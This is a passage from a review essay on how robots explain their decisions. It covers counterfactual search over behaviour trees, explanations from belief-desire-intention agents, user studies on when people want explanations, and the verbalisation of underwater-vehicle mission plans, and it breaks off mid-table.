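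Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2025), in *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions*, explain why a robot did one thing and not another using a causal model, a network of variables in which the program calculates each value from the variables that influence it. To find out what would have happened under different conditions, the program sets one variable to a new value, ignoring whatever normally determines it, and recalculates everything that depends on it. Pearl's notation for this intervention is Do(X = x).

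Most of the network follows from the shape of the tree. Every node has a variable E, which is true if the node ran, and a variable r for the status it returned. An action node also has a variable d for the action it chose. A node that did not run has the status "invalid". The program then adds these links:

| Part of the tree | Link | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any node | E → r | A node has to run before it can succeed or fail |
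| Action node | E → d → r | The node chooses an action, and the outcome depends on the choice |
| Parent node | r of each child → r of the parent | A sequence or fallback gets its status from its children |
| First child | E of the parent → E of the child | The first child runs whenever its parent does |
| Later child | r of the child before it → E of the child | In a sequence it runs after a success, in a fallback after a failure |

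For every action and condition, the designer has to list the state variables that the node reads, those it can change and the actions it can choose. The designer also has to supply a state model of how these variables affect one another. For the cup robot, the state model might contain the rule that the cup is visible if the light is on and the cup is on the table. The "Look for cup" node reads the variable that records whether the cup is visible.

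While the robot works, it stores every change to a state variable and the status of each node that runs. Love and colleagues call this record an episodic memory. It lets the program restore the values from the moment a user asks about.

### Why the robot did not grasp the cup

A question has the form why(A, B), where A is what happened and B is something else that could have happened in its place. "Why didn't you grasp the cup?" becomes:

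why(E of "Grasp cup" = false, E of "Grasp cup" = true)

The program keeps only the variables that can influence the one in the question, which removes "Ask for help" and "Carry cup to user". It then changes the remaining variables one at a time and recalculates. These are some of the changes for the dark room:

| Change | Result | Does "Grasp cup" run? |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | The cup is visible, and "Look for cup" succeeds | Yes |
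| Cup visible | "Look for cup" succeeds | Yes |
| "Look for cup" returns success | "Pick up cup" continues | Yes |
| Cup not on the table | The cup is still not visible | No |
| "Holding cup?" returns success | "Get cup" succeeds without picking anything up | No |
| "Drive to table" returns failure | "Pick up cup" stops earlier | No |

Only the three changes marked "yes" produce a grasp, so the program returns three explanations. One of them is "I did not grasp the cup because the light was off. If the light had been on, I would have tried to grasp it." Han's algorithms could not have produced this explanation, because they only explain a node that is running, and "Grasp cup" never ran.

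If no single change is enough, the program tries pairs, then larger groups up to a set limit. Suppose the light is off and somebody has also put the cup in a cupboard. Making the cup visible would still be enough, so the program stops at single changes and reports that the cup was not visible. The user learns that the light was off and the cup was not on the table only by asking why the cup was not visible.

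Checking larger groups of changes takes a lot of computation. If each of N variables can take R other values, there are C(N, D) × R^D ways to change D of them at once, where C(N, D) is the number of ways to choose D variables from N. For 100 variables with three other values each, there are 300 single changes and 44,550 pairs of changes.

Follow-up questions can also trace a cause to an earlier tick. The network covers a single tick and has a separate version of a state variable for each stage at which its value may change. Each variable starts a tick with the value it had at the end of the previous one. Suppose the robot has picked up the cup, drops it while crossing a door sill, and turns back at the next tick. If the user asks why it did not continue towards them, the robot can answer that it was not holding the cup. If the user then asks why it was not holding the cup, the program searches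 the previous tick and can name the sill, provided the designer included door sills in the state model.

### Tests of the search

Love and colleagues tested their program by running each simulated robot twice, changing one starting value between runs. They found the first difference in behaviour, had the program explain it, and counted the explanation as a success if the changed variable was among the reasons. They tested randomly generated trees and a simulated robot that gives a person memory exercises. The robot shows a sequence of symbols, waits for the person to repeat it, and then decides whether to go on, show it again or stop.

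| | Random trees | Memory exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 450 combinations, with 2 to 8 actions and conditions | One tree with 33 nodes, 18 of them actions and conditions |
| State variables | 4 to 12 | 26 |
| Comparisons in which behaviour differed | 687 of 1,800 | 196 of 200 |
| Changed variable found | 100% | 100% |
| Explanations per question, average (most) | 3.7 (14) | 9.7 (37) |
| Time per question, average (longest) | 0.03 seconds (0.37) | 0.52 seconds (1.30) |

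The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because the program tries every single change. If nothing in the simulation is random, changing the variable back restores the original behaviour, so the program should always find the right variable as long as the causal model is correct. In the memory exercise, the model's assumptions about people matched the rules that drove the simulated person. Love and colleagues show by example that a link missing from the model can hide a true reason, but they did not measure how often this would happen in a busy engineer's model.

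The score also doesn't account for how many explanations the program returns. For simulated users with no memory, it returned nearly 19 on average. All of them were correct in the model, but nobody would want to hear that many answers to one question. Love and colleagues suggest filtering them, for instance by how plausible each imagined situation is.

A physical robot would be harder to explain. The method assumes that a node always gives the same result in the same situation, but real grippers sometimes slip. It also works out what a node would have done by running its code with different inputs. Running "Grasp cup" again would move the arm, so the designer would need a simulated version of that node. The method does not yet cover parallel nodes or decorators, such as the retries that the gearbox robot relied on throughout.

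### Against a language model

Love and colleagues gave the same questions about the memory exercise to two language models, phi4 (14 billion parameters) and a version of DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion). The prompt described the task, the tree and the state model, and included the stored record and examples of correct answers. The models had to give a single reason in one version and several reasons, each with its counterfactual, in the other.

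| Method | Changed variable found | Reasons also on the search's list | Answers with a variable that does not exist | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal search | 100% | – | None | 0.5 seconds |
| phi4, one reason | 6% | 4% | 188 of 190 | 2.3 seconds |
| phi4, several reasons | 20% | 22% | 161 of 195 | 4.3 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, one reason | 45% | 59% | 8 of 195 | 14.3 seconds |
| DeepSeek-R1, several reasons | 53% | 53% | 31 of 179 | 23.8 seconds |

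The search was on average between 4.5 and 46 times as fast as the models. It was also more often correct, but by less than the first column suggests. A model allowed only one reason can give a good one and still miss the variable that the researchers changed, while the search returns its whole list. The second column is fairer to the models, although it uses the search's own answers as the standard. That is acceptable here because the causal model was correct, but it would not be if the designer had left something out.

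Some of the invented variables were close to real names, such as "UserEngagementLevel" for "UserEngagement", and a program could correct these by allowing only names from the tree and state model. Others, such as "SequenceEffectiveness", corresponded to nothing in either. Both language models were small enough to run on one desktop computer, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. Love and colleagues concede that a chain of models with separate tasks might have done better, but they expect it would still invent reasons. They would use a language model to translate a user's question into the formal query and to put the answer into words, and leave the search for reasons to the causal model.

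### How readable a tree is

Han and colleagues call behaviour trees "inherently user-friendly through human readability", and other roboticists often make similar claims. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026) lists readability among the main advantages of behaviour trees because it helps with editing, analysis and validation. Programmers and their software do those jobs, and a tree that suits them may still confuse someone waiting for the robot to bring a cup.

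Even people who work with robots disagree about how easy behaviour trees are to understand. In *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026), participants at one company found trees easier to understand than the state machines they had used before (diagrams of states joined by arrows for transitions), but harder to start programming with. Three respondents thought that trees had made robots' missions harder to understand. One of them pointed out that most of the people involved already knew state machines. Two others said that trees took some effort at first but were worth it. Another practitioner wrote that "visualizing large trees can sometimes be intimidating", especially when they contain too much fine detail.

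These are opinions, and a person can find a diagram clear and still misread it, as many who watched the R5 did. Direct tests of comprehension seem to be rare. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) lists comparisons of behaviour trees with state machines, but only one, from 2025, examines comprehension. The others deal with programming effort, tool support and the code of existing projects.

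Besides a tree's size, another difficulty is that its nodes share data that the branches do not show. In the cup tree, "Look for cup" would store the cup's position and "Grasp cup" would read it. If somebody moves the cup in between, the robot reaches for an empty spot, and the tree's shape does not explain why. Han and colleagues met this problem when they let users request an extra task. The robot could not run "place screw" on its own, because that step needs a position that an earlier step works out. Their program has to move up the tree until it finds a branch that produces all the data that branch uses.

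Shared data can make a tree unpredictable in a stronger sense. *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees* (2024) proves that trees with memory are as powerful as either a finite state machine or a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, depending on the restrictions placed on them. For trees as powerful as a Turing machine, no general procedure can determine in advance whether a given node will ever run. Even in an ordinary case, a drawing can leave out a lot. The 33 nodes of the memory exercise became a causal model with 177 variables and 406 links.

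Some of the reasons for the robot's actions are inside the nodes. In the memory exercise, a single node called "RepeatOrEnd" determines whether the robot shows a sequence again. It reads six variables, including how frustrated the person seems, but someone looking at the tree would see only the node's name. In an example from Love and colleagues, the robot ends the task because frustration is 0.8, and would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or below.

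Other reasons are not in the tree. Han's taxi takes a three-step detour to avoid a toll because the researchers trained it to treat one toll as worse than three extra steps. They converted the trained behaviour into a tree, which contains the moves but not that trade-off. For a user who would rather pay the toll, Han and colleagues put the taxi's tree next to the one the user expects and highlight the differences. The user can see where the two routes differ, but has to learn elsewhere how the taxi weighs a toll against extra steps.

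### Trees from language models

Readability matters more when a language model writes the tree, because no programmer knows the tree from building it. The usual measures of such trees give little indication of whether a person could follow them. *BTGenBot-2* (2026) describes a language model with about a billion parameters, trained to write behaviour trees. In a preliminary test on 250 trees, its output shared more words and word sequences with reference trees than the output of much larger models did, including GPT-5. The paper warns that such scores are not a strict test of whether a tree makes sense. *CommandSwarm* (2026), which compares eleven open models that write trees for groups of robots, also uses scores based on overlapping text.

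*Towards An LLM-Driven Unified Conversion Framework for BT and FSM* (2026), on using a language model to convert trees into state machines and back, measures what it calls readability by counting the nodes, states and connecting lines in the diagram. A smaller diagram is often easier to read, but a designer can also shrink a diagram by hiding several decisions in a single box such as "RepeatOrEnd".

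A paper's title may use the word "interpretable" only because the robot is controlled by a behaviour tree. In *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models*, Chekam, Pastor-Martinez and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn typed requests into commands, which a behaviour tree coordinates on a walking robot or a drone. They set out to measure success, delay and robustness, and report that the system carried out about 94 per cent of requests correctly. Researchers could obtain that figure without ever showing the tree to a user.

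In at least one study, which Love and colleagues cite, people judged a language model's explanations of a behaviour tree. LeMasurier and others reported in that 2024 study that participants found the model's explanations of a robot's failures less understandable and less trustworthy than sentences from fixed templates.

Text overlap can also miss an error that stops the robot. If a model wrote "sequence" instead of "fallback" for "Get cup", the file would match the reference almost word for word. But "Holding cup?" would fail at the first tick, so the sequence would stop and the robot would never set off for the table.

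## Belief-desire-intention robots and the choice of when to explain and what to say

The cup robot could mention the light only because its designer had added a model of what makes a cup visible. A BDI agent already stores its beliefs and goals under names that people chose, so its log contains several possible reasons for each action. The programmer has to decide which of these reasons the robot should mention, and when.

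### Fetching a beer or ordering one

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, describe a household robot whose owner asks for a beer. They wrote its plans in AgentSpeak, a programming language for BDI agents. Each plan has a trigger (the event it responds to), a context condition (what the robot has to believe before it can use the plan) and a body of actions and further goals. In plain words, three of the robot's seven plans are:

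| Plan | Trigger | Context condition | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach | New goal: the owner has a beer | The robot is not at the fridge | Move towards the fridge, then set the goal again |
| Fetch | The same | The robot is at the fridge, beer is available there, and the robot is not holding one | Open the fridge, take a beer, then set the goal again |
| Order | The same | The robot is at the fridge, and no beer is available there | Order five beers |

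An event is a change in the robot's beliefs or goals. Sensor readings arrive as possible new beliefs, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) describes a belief revision function that keeps them from contradicting the old ones. The owner's request leads to a new goal. The interpreter, the program that runs the plans, finds every plan triggered by this goal and rules out those whose context conditions do not hold. It adopts one of the remaining plans as an intention and carries out the steps in the plan's body over the following cycles.

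When the owner asks, the robot is not at the fridge, so it can only use "Approach". That plan ends by setting the goal again, which counts as a new event, so the interpreter chooses afresh at the fridge. By then the robot has found the fridge empty, and it adopts "Order". An owner who expected a cold bottle may well ask why. The log offers these materials for an answer (the sentences are illustrative):

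| On record | Entry | Possible sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Cycle 3: "owner has a beer" added | I was getting you a beer. |
| Belief | Cycle 8: "beer available in fridge" removed | There was no beer in the fridge. |
| Adopted plan | Cycle 8: "Order" selected | So I ordered some. |
| Rejected plan | The text of "Fetch", logged when the robot loaded its plans | I would have taken one from the fridge if there had been any. |

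Ex-Plan needs several steps to produce the last sentence because "Fetch" never ran. To answer why the robot ordered beer instead of taking one from the fridge, it first finds the plan behind the order. It then searches the library for plans that include taking a beer and, if there are several, picks the one whose trigger and conditions most resemble those of the adopted plan. It lists the conditions that only the rejected plan has, then goes back through the log to find the last event that made each of them false. Here, that event is the removal of the belief at cycle 8. Unlike the causal search of a behaviour tree, Ex-Plan does not simulate what would otherwise have happened.

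Davies and Esfandiari overlook that, by this rule, the list should also include the condition that the robot is not already holding a beer. The condition was true at the time, so the search through the log should find no event for it, and the answer stays the same. They tried the method on three scripted scenarios, without users.

### Goals, beliefs and preferences

If "Order" had no condition about the fridge, the robot could use either plan when there was beer inside. The log would then show which plan the interpreter adopted but, as Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge, not necessarily why. The interpreter may have chosen that plan because it comes first in the file or because the designer preferred it.

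Early work on explaining BDI agents dealt with goals and beliefs. In *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*, Harbers, Van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) developed a model for virtual characters in training exercises, whose behaviour trainees must understand to learn from it. They asked 20 trainees which of four kinds of explanation they found most useful, and used the answers to discuss which kind suits which conditions.

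In 2021, Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues added preferences in *Why Bad Coffee?*. They drew on Bertram Malle's finding that people explain their own actions by beliefs, desires and "valuings", meaning their liking or dislike for an action or its outcome. In their example, a visitor to a university can get free but bad coffee from a kitchen, good coffee from a machine in a colleague's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. The designer labels each option with its quality, cost and distance, and states which of these matters most. If the visitor goes to the shop, the program can give as reasons that he had money, that the colleague was out and that he preferred the shop's coffee to the kitchen's.

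Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations of a choice about where to get coffee. The two highest-ranked explanations both included a preference, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop". An explanation in the format Harbers had proposed, which gives a goal and a belief ("I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room"), ranked lower.

In a later survey, reported in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023), participants judged five explanations of why a phone assistant bought a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Including a preference multiplied the odds that participants would favour an explanation by about 11, while a belief multiplied them by 2.3 and a goal by 1.7. Including a link to a later step (the assistant bought the ticket so that the user could take the bus)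 cut the odds by 69 per cent. Only one explanation contained such a link, and it was also the longest, so its length may have put people off. But participants' favourite, which combined beliefs with a preference, was longer than two of the others, so they did not simply favour brevity.

A preference is a faithful reason only if it affected the choice. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, the designer writes preferences down beforehand. The basic version of the method in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) infers them from the choice. If the robot could have used either of two plans, the explanation includes a preference for the one it used. If the interpreter takes the first usable plan in the file, this method would present the order of the plans as a preference that nobody had.

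### Six explanations for a robot in a kitchen

These studies tested what an explanation should contain. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, also asked when people want one. In their main example, a user asks a robot to put the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it drives to the dishwasher first and opens it.

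The participants were 33 volunteers from several academic institutions, 70 per cent of them aged 25 to 34. They saw a still picture of the robot in a kitchen and read at least three of six short scenarios, each with an action likely to be unexpected. For each scenario, they rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated six possible explanations from 1 (not useful at all) to 5 (very useful). The analysis of surprise used 120 responses.

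Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). The interval is probably too narrow, because each person gave several responses and Wang and colleagues do not mention correcting for this. If the ratings went into the model as 1 to 5, the published coefficients imply that the chance of wanting an explanation was 42 per cent at a rating of 1 (not at all surprised), 71 per cent at 2 and 89 per cent at 3.

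The next table gives the average usefulness of each kind of explanation, with standard deviations in brackets. The sentences illustrate each kind for the dishwasher scenario.

| Content | Illustrative sentence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Key contextual factors | The dishwasher is closed, and I cannot open it while holding cups. | 4.38 (0.87) |
| Key factors and a redundant action | The same, followed by "Then I will drive to the table." | 4.06 (1.01) |
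| Extensive beliefs | The cups are on the table, the table is near me, the dishwasher is closed, and I cannot open it while holding cups. | 3.88 (1.09) |
| Extensive intentions | I will open the dishwasher, collect the cups, load them and close the door. | 3.34 (1.20) |
| High-level goal | I am tidying the kitchen. | 1.59 (0.89) |
| A single action | I am driving to the dishwasher. | 1.53 (0.88) |

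Wang and colleagues conclude that people prefer concise explanations that give the intention and the relevant circumstances. The evidence for including the circumstances is much stronger than the evidence for being concise. Replacing the circumstances with a goal lowered scores by almost three points, while adding a redundant action lowered them by a third of a point. The paper reports no significance tests for either difference.

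The low score for goals is consistent with the earlier surveys, in which mentioning a goal helped a little, because Wang's participants had just read what the user asked for and learned nothing new from the goal. Someone who walks into the kitchen halfway through the task may find the goal more useful. None of the six types was a preference, so the study cannot show whether preferences matter as much to a kitchen robot's user as they did to people reading about coffee.

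### From the survey to two algorithms

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into two algorithms. The first determines when to explain. For every action *a*, the robot keeps a set N(*a*) of the actions that the user expects to follow it. When the robot adopts a plan, it checks whether each action is in the set for the action before it. If not, the robot marks the action for explanation and adds it to that set, so it explains each pair only once. A designer can fill the sets in advance with obvious pairs, such as opening a door and driving through it, and can keep separate sets for different users.

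The second algorithm builds the explanation just before the robot acts. Plans can contain smaller plans, so the algorithm collects the context conditions along the chain from the current plan up to the user's original task. It then looks for the next action that will change one of these conditions. For the trip to the dishwasher, the condition is that the door is closed and the action is opening it, so the explanation is something like "The dishwasher is closed, so I am going there to open it."

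The algorithms as printed would not quite produce this sentence. The first compares actions only within a single plan and never checks the plan's first action. Driving to the dishwasher is probably the first action of the small plan for opening it, so the robot would have to compare it with the last action of the previous plan. The formula in the second algorithm collects conditions from the larger plans but omits the current plan's condition, although the accompanying text includes it. Both problems are easy to correct.

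A missing reason is harder to fix. A closed door explains why the robot opens the dishwasher, but not why it does so before collecting the cups. It opens the dishwasher first because its hands will be full once it has the cups. If the designer handled this only by ordering the steps, and never wrote it as a condition, the algorithm cannot find that reason.

Wang and colleagues built a working version in Jason, a platform for BDI agents, with a simulated household robot. They have not yet tested the explanations with users or on a physical robot.

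### Explanations that lower confidence

In his 2026 study, Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received no explanations, another received full explanations, and another received contrastive ones, which give only the reasons that separate the action from one alternative. In the coffee example, the contrastive explanation gives two reasons instead of six.

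People trusted both machines more with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations, 3.0 with full ones and 3.33 with none. For the drone, the medians were 3.67, 3.17 and 3.5. Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got no explanation were significantly more confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who got the full one.

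In one of those scenarios, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula. Few people would find this surprising, so listing four reasons for it may have made a simple action seem questionable. In the other scenario, a drone agrees to guide a rescuer and then flies towards a charging station, which looks odd. A full explanation lowered confidence there too, so explaining an unexpected action does not always help.

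The wording of the explanations may account for some of the contrastive version's advantage in trust. In the other two drone scenarios, the drone has agreed to deliver supplies, but the full explanation mentions "a task to guide the first responder". The contrastive version omits that phrase.

The spatula scenario also shows why the observer's expectations matter. The contrastive explanation compared the action with tossing the pancake, so it was only "I did this because I have a spatula". Participants preferred the full version, which also mentioned that the first side was ready. Winikoff suggests that they had not thought of tossing, and recommends letting users name the alternative. A robot that explains itself unasked has to guess both whether the person is surprised and what they expected.

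### When people want to know

Other studies broadly support a link between unexpected events and the wish for an explanation. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), 186 people watched 16 videos of successes, errors and tasks beyond a robot's abilities. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, people expected explanations more after errors or unexpected behaviour than after routine success. *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) suggests that people want to know what to fix after a failure, and to understand how the robot arrived at its action after an unexpected success.

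But Wang's survey cannot show that people want explanations only when they are surprised, since it included no ordinary actions for comparison. By the estimate above, about two in five people wanted one even when they were not surprised at all. Saying yes in a questionnaire also takes little effort, whereas a real explanation takes time and may interrupt a conversation.

In *When to Explain* (2026), Love, Bermejo and colleagues studied a robot in the homes of eight people with an average age of 82. The robot fetched household objects, and the researchers arranged for it to fail sometimes. During the visits, people generally wanted short explanations, with more detail after failures so that they could remove the obstacle. Six of them later discussed the robot in two groups. One group now liked longer explanations, partly for the company, while the other preferred none, even after a failure.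 The same person can therefore want different responses to the same failure on different days.

A robot would have trouble detecting surprise, even if surprise were the right trigger. Wang's sets record which action follows which, but not the circumstances. Once the robot has explained why it drives to the dishwasher first, it will say nothing the next time, even if the door is already open and the trip makes no sense. If the sets start out empty, the robot would explain too often. With 20 actions, it has 380 ordered pairs of different actions, and it would explain each pair the first time it came up. Separate sets for each user help only if the robot knows who was in the room and paying attention.

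Inaction can be surprising too. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), people watched videos of a robot that failed to hand over a cup. They wanted an explanation in all six conditions, including those where the robot did not move its arm. A program that compares each action with the next has no actions to compare when the robot does nothing.

A designer could leave the detection to the user by providing a button like the one in the bus ticket survey. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) suggests treating explanation as one of the robot's actions and letting a learning algorithm work out when to use it. The algorithm could learn to wait while someone is busy, but its decisions to stay silent might then need explaining too. It is also unclear whether limiting explanations to unexpected events improves understanding, since the small HRIVST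 study found no significant difference between doing so and explaining throughout.

A button and a surprise detector can also both fail when someone misunderstands the robot but is not surprised by it. Suppose the beer robot's camera is faulty and the robot wrongly believes that the fridge is empty. An owner who thinks the beer has probably run out will not be surprised by the order. He will not press the button, and a detector that correctly predicts his reaction will keep the robot silent. If the robot had said "There was no beer in the fridge", he could have opened the door and found the fault.

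## Underwater vehicles and the wording of a mission plan for a distant operator

Someone who monitors an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) from a control room on shore can't see the vehicle or its surroundings, so they can't check its reports as the beer robot's owner can by opening the fridge. They know only what the vehicle sends back. *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (Robb, Scharff Willners and colleagues, 2018) explains that this can be very little, because a vehicle deep under water can communicate only by sound. The modems in the paper's trial had a maximum range of 3,500 metres and sent at most 13.9 kilobits a second. If a CoBot sent all of its roughly 3,000 internal messages a second over such a link, each would get fewer than five bits, which is less than one letter of text. Some messages would also arrive late or not at all.

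An AUV therefore has to act alone for long stretches, and it may do things the operator did not expect. Robb and colleagues used Neptune, SeeByte's control software, which may reassign an objective from the vehicle the operator chose to another if currents or the vehicles' abilities favour the change. *Towards Explaining Autonomy with Verbalised Decision Tree States* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle breaking off its journey to surface for a GPS fix, which can surprise operators. An operator who mistakes this for a fault might abort a mission that is going well.

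### An expert thinks aloud

Researchers at Heriot-Watt University and SeeByte, both in Edinburgh, built a chat interface called MIRIAM that runs beside the operator's map. It stores mission data from Neptune in a database, looks up the answer to a typed or spoken question and fills in a sentence template. MIRIAM runs on shore, so its sentences don't use the acoustic link's capacity. Robb and colleagues tried it in a Scottish sea loch, where an operator on land asked about a real AUV's survey while a surface vehicle relayed the data by wifi. The trial exposed a flaw in MIRIAM's search for vehicles, which was designed for vehicles that were always within wifi range, as they had been in the simulator.

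A database of positions and objectives can show an operator where the vehicle is, but not why it is coming up. To supply reasons, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, had an expert watch videos of missions on the map display and explain aloud what the vehicle was doing. They turned these remarks into a decision tree that links each behaviour to its possible reasons. When an operator asks a why question, MIRIAM checks the tree against the mission's current status and history, and estimates how probable each reason is. Its answer gives this probability as high (above 80 per cent), medium (40 to 80) or low confidence.

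If an operator asks why the vehicle is spiralling upwards on its way to a survey area, MIRIAM gives two possible reasons, each with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing for a GPS fix or rising to the depth at which it travels safely. If the operator asks again once the vehicle has reached the area, MIRIAM has more data and gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. Operators can also ask why the vehicle is not doing something. For example, if it has gone a long time without a GPS fix, MIRIAM lists the constraints that, according to the expert, prevent one.

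### How many reasons, and in how much detail

A second paper by the same team, *Explainable Autonomy* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018), tested how such answers should be worded. The 21 participants, who all worked with AUV software, watched three mission videos in which an operator questioned MIRIAM. They were split into three groups of seven, and each group saw different answers.

The researchers varied the completeness of an answer (how many reasons it gave) and its soundness (how much detail it gave). A brief answer might mention only the GPS fix, while a detailed one adds that the fix improves the survey data. A detailed reason from a mistaken tree would still count as sound, so soundness here does not mean faithfulness.

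Participants rated most items from 1 to 7. The table gives the averages.

| | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand how AUVs work | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Helped me understand what the AUVs were doing | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| Worth reading | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Trust | 77% | 68% | 72% |

Explanations with several brief reasons scored significantly higher than the other two styles on both questions about understanding. The differences in the last two rows were not significant. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that experts do not need the extra detail, and that a single reason causes confusion when it later changes. In the second video, MIRIAM's most likely reason changed between two answers, so people who had seen only one reason might have thought the program had changed its mind. However, the single-reason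 group's rating for how AUVs work rose with each video and was the highest of the three groups by the end.

These are participants' opinions of their own understanding, and the R5 studies found such opinions to be a poor guide to accuracy. The statistics also look too favourable. The published test value for the two understanding scores combined is 17.8, which 21 independent scores could reach only if the three groups hardly overlapped, yet two of the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers probably counted each person's ratings of the three videos as if they came from different people. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), a later paper on MIRIAM, reports only that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models.

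### Whose reasons they are

MIRIAM's main weakness is that its reasons come from the expert's tree rather than from the controller. If SeeByte changed the rule for surfacing and nobody updated the tree, MIRIAM would still give the old reason, possibly with high confidence, because the confidence level depends on how well the mission data fit the tree.

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues accept this because their expert belongs to the same group of users as the operators, so the explanations should match how operators already think about the vehicle. They do not expect the same match for a home robot, whose users think about it differently from planning experts. Their method also works with any kind of controller, including a neural network.

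Their argument supports the claim that operators will understand the answers, but not the claim that the answers are faithful. The shared background may even hide errors, since an operator who thinks like the expert is likely to find the expert's mistakes plausible.

Later work tied the reasons more closely to what vehicles do. Gavriilidis, Munafo and colleagues (2023), in *A Surrogate Model Framework for Explainable Autonomous Behaviour*, trained a decision tree on 5,056 records from ten simulated missions with surface vehicles. The tree used five variables, such as the current objective and whether there was an obstacle, to predict which of six behaviours the vehicle was showing. It was right about 90 per cent of the time in simulation and 99 per cent on 1,331 records from a trial on the Charles River in Boston. The trial was probably easier because it did not include holding position,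 which the tree had confused with other behaviours.

Even so, one of the four example explanations that Gavriilidis and colleagues published was false. The vehicle had already started its survey, but the variable for its progress led the tree to the wrong explanation. They suspect that the controller uses some internal state that their program did not record. A correct prediction can also come with a wrong reason, because two variables may change together when only one affects the controller.

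### From an action schema to a sentence

If a planning program chooses the vehicle's actions, software can take the wording from the plan. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues, 2021) describes such software for an autonomous underwater vehicle that maps structures, turns valves and inspects rocks.

A PDDL model has two parts. The domain defines the possible facts, called predicates, and the actions. The problem lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goals. Each action appears in the domain as a schema with variables, marked by question marks, in place of particular vehicles and points. In a simplified, illustrative form, the schema for moving the AUV is:

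```
(:durative-action navigation
  :parameters (?r - robot ?from ?to - point)
  :duration (= ?duration (/ (distance ?from ?to) (speed ?r)))
  :condition (and (at start (available ?r))
                  (at start (at ?r ?from))
                  (at start (connected ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (available ?r)))
               (at start (not (at ?r ?from)))
               (at end (at ?r ?to))
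               (at end (available ?r))))
```

The action's preconditions are that the vehicle is free, is at the starting point, and has a connection to the destination. Once it sets off, it is no longer free or at the starting point. When the action ends, it is at the destination and free again. KCL Planning's *Nessie AUV Inspection task*, a PDDL domain for an AUV that inspected pipes and pillars at a diving centre, also has the predicates "at" and "connected".

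The planner replaces the variables with real names and adds a start time and a duration. For a move that starts at 0 seconds and takes 10, the plan contains the line "0.000: (navigation auv wp0 wp10) [10.000]". The program turns the parts of the model into text as follows:

| Part of the model | What the program reads | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Facts before the action | at auv wp0; available auv | The AUV is at point 0 and is available. (illustrative) |
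| Line of the plan | navigation, auv, wp0, wp10 | "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10." |
| Effect at the end | at auv wp10 | "Auv is now located at wp10." |

A software library corrects the tense and grammar. The program announces the effect only when the execution system reports that the vehicle has completed the action, so the last sentence is based on more than the plan's prediction. The text uses the precondition to describe the situation beforehand, but does not present it as a reason or tell the operator what the move is for.

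*PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) finds an action's purpose by looking for causal links, in which one action's effect satisfies a later action's precondition. Shakey's triangular table stored the same kind of information half a century earlier. In the AUV's plan, a move to point 25 makes "at auv wp25" true, and the vehicle has to be there to turn the valve. PlanVerb could therefore produce a sentence such as "The AUV will travel to point 25 so it can turn the valve." The domain's designer adds a comment to each action, specifying a verb, a subject and phrases such as "to the ?to". The program can also shorten a plan by merging several moves into one.

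Canal and colleagues showed 42 people a list of steps and a summary with reasons, both describing the same plan for two office robots, and asked why the robots took certain actions. More than 80 per cent answered each question correctly with the summary, compared with about half with the list. Like the R5's drive labels, the summary stated many of the answers outright. It was also shorter than the list, and the survey did not separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the shorter length.

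A causal link shows what a step is for, but not why the planner chose it over another step that would also have worked. A sentence based on that link is also only as reliable as the check on the preconditions. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations* (Ellis, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the mission plan with the operator, using actions, preconditions and effects stored in an ontology. The best of three models met all the preconditions in every plan for a simple inspection, but in only 40 per cent of plans for testing anodes, the metal parts that protect a structure from corrosion. In many of the other plans, it would be false to say that the vehicle takes one step "so it can" take a later one. By contrast, a planner that searches a PDDL model accepts a step only if the model's conditions hold.

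### Reporting a change of plan

Conditions at sea may make a valid plan impossible to carry out. In the 2021 system, a monitoring component compares the mission's progress with the plan and with a library of known failures. If it finds a problem, it changes the facts or goals and has the planner start again from the current state. The verbaliser then reports the cancelled action, the type of failure and the level of risk. Gavriilidis and colleagues work through a mission with two failures:

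| Event | Change to the plan | Report to the operator |
|---|---|---|
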